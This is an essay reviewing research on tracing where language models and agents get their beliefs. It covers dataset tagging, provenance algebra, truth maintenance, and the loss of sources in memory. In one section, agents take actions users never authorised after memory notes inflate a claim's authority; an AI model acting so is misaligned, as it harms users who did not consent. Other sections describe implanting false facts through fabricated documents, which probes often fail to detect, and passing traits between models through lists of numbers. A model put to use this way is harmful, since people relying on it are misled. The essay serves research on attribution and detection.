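Developers could instead attach labels to the data before training, as Khalifa and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They gave each training document an identifier, then used some of the documents to teach the model to cite the relevant document's identifier when answering questions. They tested whether the model could also cite the other documents, which it had seen with their identifiers but never practised citing.

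Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, label whole datasets instead of individual documents. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, covering fictional authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. Each example appeared in two forms. The ordinary form had a question and an answer. The other began with a special debugging marker and ended with the dataset's tag. The training loss combined the two:

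*L* = *L*(ordinary) + β *L*(debugging)

β sets how much the tags count. After training, a developer who puts the marker before a question gets an answer followed by a tag, while other users see only the answer.

#### Memory of a source or recognition of a topic

On new questions, the models gave the right tag about 96 percent of the time. However, a separate classifier with 1 billion parameters reached 98 to 99 percent using only the text of the answer. The five datasets differ so much in subject and style that a system can identify the source without any trace of how the model learned the answer. For example, a model could label an answer about a rash "medical" based on its subject alone.

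Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by turning questions into multiple-choice items with a single letter as the answer. The classifier and the search methods then did badly while DebugLM still performed well, but the comparison is unfair because DebugLM received the question and the others received only the letter. Their test with reworded questions has a similar weakness. The models scored 100 percent, but every question was about the fictional authors, so a model that always gave the tag for the fictional authors would have scored the same.

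A better test would divide one dataset at random, give the halves different tags, and ask about facts that appear in only one half. Both halves would then have the same topics and style, so a model could give the right tag only if it had learned which half the fact came from.

#### Answers that need two sources

Some answers combine facts from several sources. To test such cases, Mo and colleagues trained the models on questions that each needed one source, then asked questions that needed two. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once. The models succeeded more than 99 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent for the classifier.

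This is an easy standard to meet. If each answer named one of the two right tags at random, the chance of seeing both in ten answers would be

1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 99.8%

The measure also doesn't penalise wrong tags that appear along the way. When the researchers made the Llama model choose its most likely words almost every time, its success rate fell to 82 percent. Llama's answers were right only 30 percent of the time and Qwen's only 21 percent, so most of the successful traces probably led from wrong answers to the right sources.

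#### The cost of the labels

After the training, Llama's score fell from 58.6 to 52.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 79.2 to 73.6 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Qwen lost 1.4 and 2.3 points on the same tests. Mo and colleagues call the results comparable to the original models', which is reasonable for Qwen but generous for Llama. They didn't report these scores for models trained the same way without tags, so the tags may not be responsible for the loss.

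The method also has to be in place before training, and Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources. A tag for a large dataset may be enough for a developer looking for the cause of harmful answers, but the teacher couldn't use it to find the right page.

### False facts that behave like knowledge

A model's behaviour could perhaps reveal that it learned something from a bad source. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how far a false fact can pass for ordinary knowledge. They chose 24 false facts that varied in plausibility:

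| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| A plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| An obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

For each fact, they described a world where it was true and had a model write news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents from that world. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

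The researchers tested whether the model would use a false fact in related tasks as well as repeat it. One false fact was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The models usually applied what they had learned from the documents, even in estimates several steps removed from the original claim, unless the claim was obviously false.

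Most of the beliefs also survived when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, and when another model argued against the fact over four turns. Extra reasoning made almost no difference in a test with Qwen3-32B, which sometimes mentioned that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. When the researchers put a false fact in the system prompt instead, the model used it in its work but often gave it up under pressure, so it held the beliefs from fabricated documents more firmly than those from the prompt.

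#### When researchers could detect the implanted facts

Training on the obvious falsehoods had less stable effects. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. The probes mostly classified the implanted facts as true and the facts they had replaced as false. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

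A successful detection doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the fact. The fabricated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have relied partly on traces of this style.

These probes tested for falsehood, and the experiment included implanted true facts to keep the probes from simply detecting implantation. It therefore does not show whether a different probe could identify which facts came from the fabricated documents. It does show that a plausible falsehood can be hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge by its content, by how the model uses it, or by these probes of the model's hidden states.

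### Traits that the training data never mention

The content of the training data can be just as uninformative. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a second model on the filtered lists, which contained only numbers, and the second model became fonder of owls too.

This worked when both models started from the same or closely matched weights, and generally failed otherwise. The lists evidently did not encode the owls in a way that any model could learn to read. When two models share starting weights, training one to imitate the other's output also moves its weights toward the other's, which can transfer traits unrelated to the text.

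Neither a search for the word "owl" nor a search for documents supporting the claim that owls are the best animal would find these lists. A label for the whole dataset could identify the source if the developer had recorded which model wrote the lists. The experiments tested preferences and other traits, so they don't show that a model can learn a fact, such as the Moon's diameter, this way.

### Papers that journals have retracted

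A journal may retract a paper because of an honest error or made-up data. A model trained on the paper keeps what it learned and may not link the finding to the retraction notice.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open-weight models by giving them the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles and asking whether each had been retracted. GPT OSS 120B wrongly classified the article as not retracted in 82 percent of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84 percent and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88 percent. Even when the models correctly identified a retraction, their reasons were often wrong.

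They rarely made the opposite mistake. Thelwall counted only 28 false claims of retraction among 34,070 articles that were not retracted. This mostly reflects a strong tendency to answer "not retracted", since a model that always gave that answer would have made no such errors. Someone checking a reading list has good reason to look up any paper a model labels as retracted, but an answer of "not retracted" is very weak evidence that a paper is sound.

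Thelwall's test measures whether models recognise retracted papers, not whether they repeat the findings. A model could fail to recognise a paper and never mention its results, or it could recognise the retraction and still repeat the finding in an answer that doesn't name the paper. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives one example, in which OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeats an invalidated claim. Neither this example nor Thelwall's percentages can be used to estimate how often models repeat invalidated claims.

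#### What a link to the paper would repair

Suppose a trial reports that a drug halves recovery time after knee surgery, and the journal later retracts the paper because the data were fabricated. A patient asks a model about the drug, and the model repeats the finding. If the software could link this answer to the trial, it could check the trial against a current list of retractions and warn the patient. This would work even if the paper was retracted after the model's training ended.

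The link would be less useful if the model had learned the finding from newspaper articles, a textbook and a patient forum, none of which cite the trial or would appear on a list of retractions. The software would also need information showing that these sources all got the claim from the same trial. Deleting the trial and retraining the model wouldn't solve the problem, because the copies could be enough to teach the claim, like the remaining pages about the Moon.

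The finding may also have affected answers that don't state it. A model that learned that the drug halves recovery time might underestimate how many hospital beds a knee clinic needs, just as Slocum and colleagues' model used the wrong baking temperature to estimate a bakery's costs. A search for the claim or a check of its citations would miss this estimate.

A label for a whole dataset would instead be too broad. DebugLM lets a developer name a dataset and have the model refuse questions related to it, which the model did almost every time in Mo and colleagues' tests. If the label covered all medical papers, blocking the retracted trial would also block the sound papers.

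Even a perfect link to the trial wouldn't show whether the drug works. The retraction, like the news about the café's order page, removes a reason to believe the claim but doesn't show that it is false, so the software would still have to look for other trials.

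## What a working record of sources would require

Developers can seldom find out which documents a model learned a fact from, but they can more easily track the sources of what an agent takes in during a task. The software around the model handles every message, web page and tool result, so it can record each source on arrival instead of reconstructing it afterwards, as recursive tracing does.

What the record has to contain depends on what the agent needs to do with it. For the café agent, the needs are these:

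| What the agent has to do | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Recheck a date where it found it | An identifier for each source, with its version and the time of reading |
| Keep a date that still has other support | Every set of sources that would be enough for the claim |
| Check its guesses before relying on them | A mark on whatever the agent inferred or assumed |
| Find a source after the early turns have gone | Links that survive paraphrase, summary and storage |
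| Avoid counting one report twice | Enough of each source's history to show whether two reports are independent |
| Stop relying on whatever a failed source led to | Links from each source to the claims and actions that depend on it |
| Explain why it booked the electrician for the 12th | Which sources it used, not only which it opened |

The version of a source document matters because an order page can show 12 March in the morning and 16 March in the afternoon at the same web address. Only one of the agent memory formats that *MemShift* (2026) discusses can record this version. The field is optional, and the format has no rule for withdrawing a memory when the document changes.

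### Truth maintenance

Decades ago, computer scientists worked out how to meet several of these needs. In Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979, a program stores each belief with its justifications, and each justification lists the beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" otherwise.

Suppose the café agent has three pieces of information about the oven:

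- *a*: the order page shows the oven leaving the warehouse on 10 March.
- *b*: the supplier's terms promise delivery in two days.
- *d*: the delivery firm has emailed to say that it will bring the oven on 12 March.

The agent can conclude from *a* and *b* together, or from *d* alone, that the oven arrives on 12 March. The program stores both justifications. If the supplier reports a fault in the order page, *a* goes out and the first justification fails, but the date stays in because of the email. If the delivery firm then withdraws its email, the date goes out too, along with any plan that depended only on that date.

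The program keeps a record of beliefs that are out, along with their justifications. If the supplier later confirms that the order page was right, *a* comes back in and so does the date. A justification can also require that some belief be absent. The agent could accept the two-day promise as long as it has no notice of a delay, and the date would go out as soon as one arrived.

Doyle's system also guards against circular support. Suppose the agent copies the date into a progress summary and later records the summary as a reason for the date. Once the date's other sources have failed, the date and the summary support only each other. The system requires a chain of reasons that starts outside this loop, so it marks both as unsupported.

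In 1986 de Kleer designed an assumption-based version of the truth maintenance system. It gives each belief a label that lists the smallest sets of assumptions sufficient for it. The label for the delivery date is {*a*, *b*}, {*d*}. To check whether the date still has support without a particular source, the program crosses out every set that contains that source and checks whether any set is left. It can therefore compare several possibilities, such as a faulty page and a mistaken email, without updating all its beliefs for each one.

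Combining these sets gives the labels for further conclusions. If the plan to connect the oven on the 12th also needs the electrician to be free that day (*f*), the plan's label is {*a*, *b*, *f*}, {*d*, *f*}. Labels can become very long. A conclusion that needs ten facts, each with two alternative sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient sets.

### Provenance polynomials

Green and colleagues (2007) gave databases an algebraic way to record the same information. Each source gets a variable. Multiplication means that a result needed both sources, and addition means that either would do. The provenance of the delivery date is

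*ab* + *d*

To withdraw a source, the program replaces its variable with 0 and the variables of the remaining sources with 1:

| Sources withdrawn | Value of *ab* + *d* | The date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 1 + 1 = 2 | Stands |
| *a* | 0 × 1 + 1 = 1 | Stands |
| *a* and *d* | 0 × 1 + 0 = 0 | Falls |

The value is the number of remaining ways to reach the date. A program can use the same expression to answer other questions by changing the rules of arithmetic. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to confirm *a*, 10 to confirm *b* and 20 to confirm *d*. If the program replaces multiplication with addition, and addition with taking the smaller number, the result is min(5 + 10, 20) = 15, so the quickest way to confirm the date takes 15 minutes.

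The algebra can also reveal that two reports are not independent. Suppose the delivery firm got its date by reading the order page, *a*, and adding its own usual travel time, *e*. Then *d* = *ae*, and the provenance becomes

*ab* + *ae* = *a*(*b* + *e*)

Both routes now depend on the order page, and if *a* fails, neither supports the date. An agent that had recorded the email as a separate source would have kept the date.

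This works only if the agent knows how the delivery firm got its date, and outside sources seldom explain that. The agent could ask, or notice that the email repeats an odd mistake from the page. Otherwise the record should mark the independence of the email and the page as unknown, because having two identifiers shows only that the agent received two messages.

### A shared vocabulary

Records are easier to exchange if programs use the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium published a vocabulary called PROV in 2013. It describes entities (such as a copy of the order page), activities (such as fetching it) and agents (such as the supplier responsible for it), and the links between them.

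*Provenance-Driven Nanopublications*, by Menotti, Marchesin and colleagues, shows PROV in use. In one example, a small file states that a gene suppresses tumours in pancreatic cancer. The link "wasDerivedFrom" leads to the database behind the claim, and "wasGeneratedBy" leads to the kind of automatic process that produced it. Such files could name only one origin, which is not enough for a claim that ten publications support and two refute. Menotti and colleagues therefore extended the vocabulary so that one claim can have several supporting and conflicting sources, and published 197,511 claims in the new form.

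PROV supplies names for links, but someone still has to find out which links are true. When a claim has two "wasDerivedFrom" links, they also don't show whether it needs both sources or only one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that PROV has no terms for one text supporting or contradicting another, because it describes how people and programs produce things and does not compare the content of those things.

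### When a language model writes the reasons

Doyle's program drew its conclusions by explicit rules, so it could log each rule and premise as it went. A language model that writes "the oven arrives on 12 March" produces no such log. *PACMI* (2026) and *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) both apply truth maintenance to agents' memories and have a model infer the dependencies from natural language. The main difficulty is inferring them accurately. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) reports that its program finds every claim that a retraction affects, including those several steps away, when it has the true dependencies.

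*Keep Your Receipts* (Choudhary, 2026) measured how accurate the links are when a model writes them. Claude Sonnet turned the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of them retracted, into a knowledge graph, a network of facts that software can search. Whenever the model decided that two names meant the same thing, or summarised a group of facts, it also had to list alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient on its own. These lists have the same form as de Kleer's labels.

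To check a list, Choudhary removed the withdrawn evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion from the rest. If it reached the conclusion at least four times, the conclusion should stay, and if it reached it at most once, the conclusion should be removed. He tested withdrawing the retracted papers and, separately, withdrawing every fact that used a particular type of relation. The lists for merged names were right in 68 and 85 percent of the decided cases, but the lists for summaries were right in only 33 and 36 percent. All the errors for summaries were cases where text stayed that should have been removed.

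The format of the lists caused much of this. Suppose a summary has two sentences, and the first rests on *a* and the second on *b*. The whole summary needs both, so its provenance is *ab*, but the software stored the evidence for all the sentences as one list of alternatives, *a* + *b*. When only *a* fails, *a* + *b* still equals 1, so the software keeps the whole summary, including the sentence that has lost its support. When Choudhary asked for a separate list for each sentence, the verdicts were right in 100 and 88 percent of cases, and the software could delete individual sentences.

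Choudhary also measured how much different kinds of cleanup improved search results. Before any cleanup, 32.2 percent of searches returned something based on retracted papers. Deleting only the facts taken directly from those papers, which is common practice, reduced this to 28.0 percent. Using the model's lists for everything except summaries, which Choudhary treated as untrustworthy, reduced it to 0.4 percent and kept nearly all the sound results.

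If the graph were rebuilt without the retracted papers, nobody could tell which changes were due to the retractions. Two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, whereas leaving out the retracted papers changed 6,248. *MemShift* makes the related point that programs for compiling software benefit from discarding outdated results because rebuilding those results gives the same output every time.

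Choudhary's figures for merged names and whole summaries come from groups of only 7 to 29 items. His test also measures whether the model would still reach a conclusion, not whether the remaining sources support it. If NASA withdrew its fact sheet, a model would probably still write that the Moon is 3,475 kilometres across, because it can take the figure from its weights. The claim would count as sound under the test even if no remaining document gave the diameter.

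### Sources lost when a memory is written

Agents that work across many sessions usually condense old conversations into short notes, which may not record where the information came from. To measure how often the source is lost, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 350 pairs of conversations for *When Memory Becomes Authority*. In one conversation of each pair, the user makes a claim, such as that she lives in Seattle. In the other, the same claim comes only from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never confirms it. The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

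On average, the models left out 74.0 percent of the unconfirmed claims. They kept 8.2 percent with enough information about the source to prevent misuse, and 17.8 percent in a form that gave the claim more authority than its source had. So about two thirds of the unconfirmed claims they kept were given too much authority. This happened at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the remaining one kept no unconfirmed claims.

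Leaving a claim out can hide the problem. When the researchers marked the claim as something to keep, the share given too much authority rose from 21.6 to 55.8 percent. It fell to 9.9 percent when they also told the models to preserve who said it, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed.

They then tested what agents do with such notes. When the notes gave no sign of their source, agents took an action the user had not authorised in 50.3 percent of cases and the matching authorised action in 49.4 percent, so they did not distinguish between the two. Mentioning the source in the note's text reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5 percent. A separate label stating what the note could authorise reduced them to 5.8 percent.

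Those labels were correct because the researchers supplied them. In a complete system, a model picked the message that supported each note, and software assigned the label according to who had sent that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. This is encouraging because the model doesn't have to judge authority. But it is one system with simple rules, under which no tool result could authorise an action. The café agent would need finer rules, under which the supplier's page could authorise changing a delivery date in the calendar but not spending the owner's money.

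Ordinary programming mistakes can also make a system lose track of sources. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a memory system that merged similar lessons from past tasks and rebuilt each lesson's details from a fixed list of fields. It silently dropped any field not on the list, including the count of earlier lessons that supported the merged one. The system also counted a lesson twice if the model repeated the lesson's number during a merge. The developers now compare the total support before and after every merge.

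A summary can lose the sources even when it keeps the content. *REMORY* (2026) supplemented short summaries of long document collections with stored, learned vectors. The model's citation score rose by 4.04 points, while the share of relevant findings it recovered changed by only 0.40. Measuring only the findings would have missed nearly all of this improvement.

### Attaching a source and a degree of doubt to each belief

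A record is more useful if it affects how the agent speaks and acts. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) describes software that tags each claim as recalled from the weights, retrieved from a document, inferred by a rule or told by the user. Another program combines the tag with a confidence estimate. At high confidence, the system asserts what it recalled or retrieved but hedges what it inferred or heard from the user. At low confidence, it declines to give answers it recalled or inferred.

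The software, not the model, chooses the tag. The software looks for an answer in its own memory, then asks the model, then searches the documents, then applies a rule, and records which step succeeded. This makes the tag reliable, but it depends on trying one source at a time. An ordinary agent can draw on a document and its weights together, and the software can't observe how it combined them.

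Cochinescu tested the system on a very small model, with half a billion parameters, and 60 facts about capitals and continents. The full system confidently stated falsehoods in 1.8 percent of cases, compared with 8.7 percent for a version that asserted everything and about 3.1 percent for a version without the source tags. Most of the improvement therefore came from the confidence estimates. The tags contributed 1.2 percentage points, less than the 2 points he had set in advance as worthwhile.

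The tags also made the system too cautious. The claims it hedged mildly were right 96.8 percent of the time, and nearly all of them were inferred. A source tag can't replace a measurement of how reliable the source is. The café agent, for example, would also need to know that its order pages are usually right.

The system's handling of corrections had a similar limit. When a user contradicted a belief it held, it accepted 12 of 27 true corrections and 19 of 131 false ones, mainly because its documents supported more of the true ones. When it held no belief on the subject, it accepted every correction, including 62 false ones. The tag "told by the user" did not keep the false ones out, though it would let someone find them later.

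### When to update, hold or ignore

An agent with a perfect record still has to respond correctly to new information. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* with a benchmark called BeliefTrack. In one of its two tasks, the model diagnoses a circuit by listing every fault consistent with the readings so far. In the other, it has to list the rules that fit a series of labelled number triples.

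If the first reading shows that current is flowing, the model should rule out a dead battery and an open switch. If a later message corrects that reading, the model may have to consider both faults again. This is the same operation as restoring a belief in Doyle's system, and it requires keeping track of which reading ruled out which fault.

Xu and colleagues counted three kinds of failure:

- Failed Stay: the correct list has not changed, but the model's list is wrong.
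- Failed Update: a correction changes the list, and the model does not arrive at the new one.
- Failed Isolation: the model gets the list right until someone adds an irrelevant remark.

An example counted as a failure if the model erred on it in any of three attempts. By this strict measure, Qwen2.5-7B failed on 97 to 99 percent of examples and Qwen3.5-9B on 43 to 95 percent, depending on the task and the type of failure. In a smaller pilot study, three larger models, including GPT-5.2, made errors on 20 to 47 percent of examples. Instructions to keep track of the evidence improved performance in some cases and hurt it in others. Among the irrelevant remarks, claims of authority hurt performance most.

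Training worked better. Xu and colleagues rewarded the two small models according to how much their lists overlapped with the correct ones. The relative reduction in failure rates averaged 70.9 percent, including tests on the task that the model had not trained on. For example, training Qwen3.5-9B on circuits cut its failures to update from 62.7 to 15.9 percent on circuits and from 60 to 34 percent on number rules.

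BeliefTrack tests when to revise a belief but doesn't cover where the belief came from. Its tasks are also unusually tidy, because the researchers specified which messages count as evidence. The program that marks the answers already computes the correct list, so an agent could pass its readings of the messages to such a program instead of keeping the list itself. The café agent would still have to decide whether "I thought it was the 12th" is a correction, a requirement or a passing remark.

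### Outside logs and the model's own tracking

A software log of every message and tool result has a large advantage over a model's report of its sources, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. With such a log, it may seem unnecessary for the model to track its sources. In a survey of 71 works, Wang and colleagues distinguish links that the software logged, links that a person or model inferred later, and links that the agent declared, for instance in a citation. They regard declared links as the weakest evidence.

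A log shows what entered the conversation and who said it, but not which information the agent relied on. Suppose that at 10:02 the café agent guessed the date was 12 March, at 10:14 it opened an order page that gave the same date, and it then booked the electrician. The log would look the same whether the booking was based on the guess or the page. Wang and colleagues point out that recording every token instead of every step wouldn't help. To find out, someone would have to restart the agent from a saved state with a different date on the page and see whether the booking changes.

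Such reruns are expensive because the model's output varies, so each test has to be repeated. Testing 40 earlier turns five times each takes 200 runs for one claim. Reruns can also miss a source if another source gives the same date. Wang and colleagues still recommend that developers fund the ability to rerun an agent, and people to judge whether evidence supports claims, before they fund more detailed logs.

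For some decisions, the agent doesn't need to know which source it used. If the page turns out to be faulty but the delivery firm has independently confirmed the date, the agent can keep the date even if it hadn't read the firm's email before booking. It only has to check the date against its remaining sources. Knowing which source the agent used matters when someone wants to find out why it made a mistake, or which of its other actions relied on the faulty page.

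So the software can identify sources, store the links and withdraw claims without depending on the model. When the model makes a booking, it can note which sources it relied on, and the developers can check a sample of these notes by rerunning the agent. Something also has to check the record before the agent acts. For example, the software could look up a date's sources before every booking and stop the agent if all of them had failed. This would work even if the model could no longer identify where the date came from.

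Existing tests don't show how well such a combination works. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmarks or pairs of closely related benchmarks, and none covers the whole path from evidence and tool results through memory to the final answer, its effects and the repair of mistakes. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a memory can be traced to its source. There is no agreed definition of a complete trace, partly because one run can have several defensible sets of links. For instance, people may disagree on whether a passage that the agent read but didn't need counts as a source. The survey started from 15 works and had no independent second coder, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark.

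An outsider also has to trust whoever keeps the log. Wang and colleagues found no mention of protection against later editing in the descriptions of logging systems they reviewed. Such protection hardly matters to a developer looking for a bug, but it matters if the electrician disputes who confirmed the date.

### Storage, speed and privacy

The links take up little space. For a record of 1,000 claims, each with eight sufficient sets of three sources, they take less than 0.4 megabytes at 16 bytes per reference. Choudhary stores at most eight sets per claim, which prevents the exponential growth of de Kleer's labels. This limit can cause the software to discard a sound claim but not to keep an unsound one. Copies of the sources need far more space. At one megabyte each, 500 saved pages take 500 megabytes. Harman's worry about cluttering the mind applies more to the context window, where the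 agent should see only the entries it needs.

Looking up the links is also quick. Choudhary's software processed a withdrawal in 1 to 21 milliseconds on a graph of 24,381 items, and *Grounded Continuation* reports less than a microsecond per query for conversations of up to 2,000 turns. Calls to the model take much more computation. Choudhary's main audit of 82 merged names and summaries needed 410 calls. Cochinescu's software took 0.08 milliseconds per conversation, excluding the model's time, but its confidence estimates needed eight extra answers from the model for each new fact. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) reports better results from storing evidence and claims as separate types of memory, but this requires extra computation whenever the agent writes a memory.

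Privacy is harder, because a detailed record may contain passwords, confidential documents and private remarks. If the café owner mentions a hospital appointment on 12 March, the agent may store it as the reason for moving the delivery. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) distinguishes withdrawing information, which can leave the old evidence on file, from deleting it, which has to remove the source, anything derived from it and any stored copies. If the owner asks the agent to forget the appointment, the software would have to remove her message, the line in the progress summary and the reason attached to the new date. The links make these easier to find, but once they are deleted, the record no longer fully shows why the agent moved the delivery.
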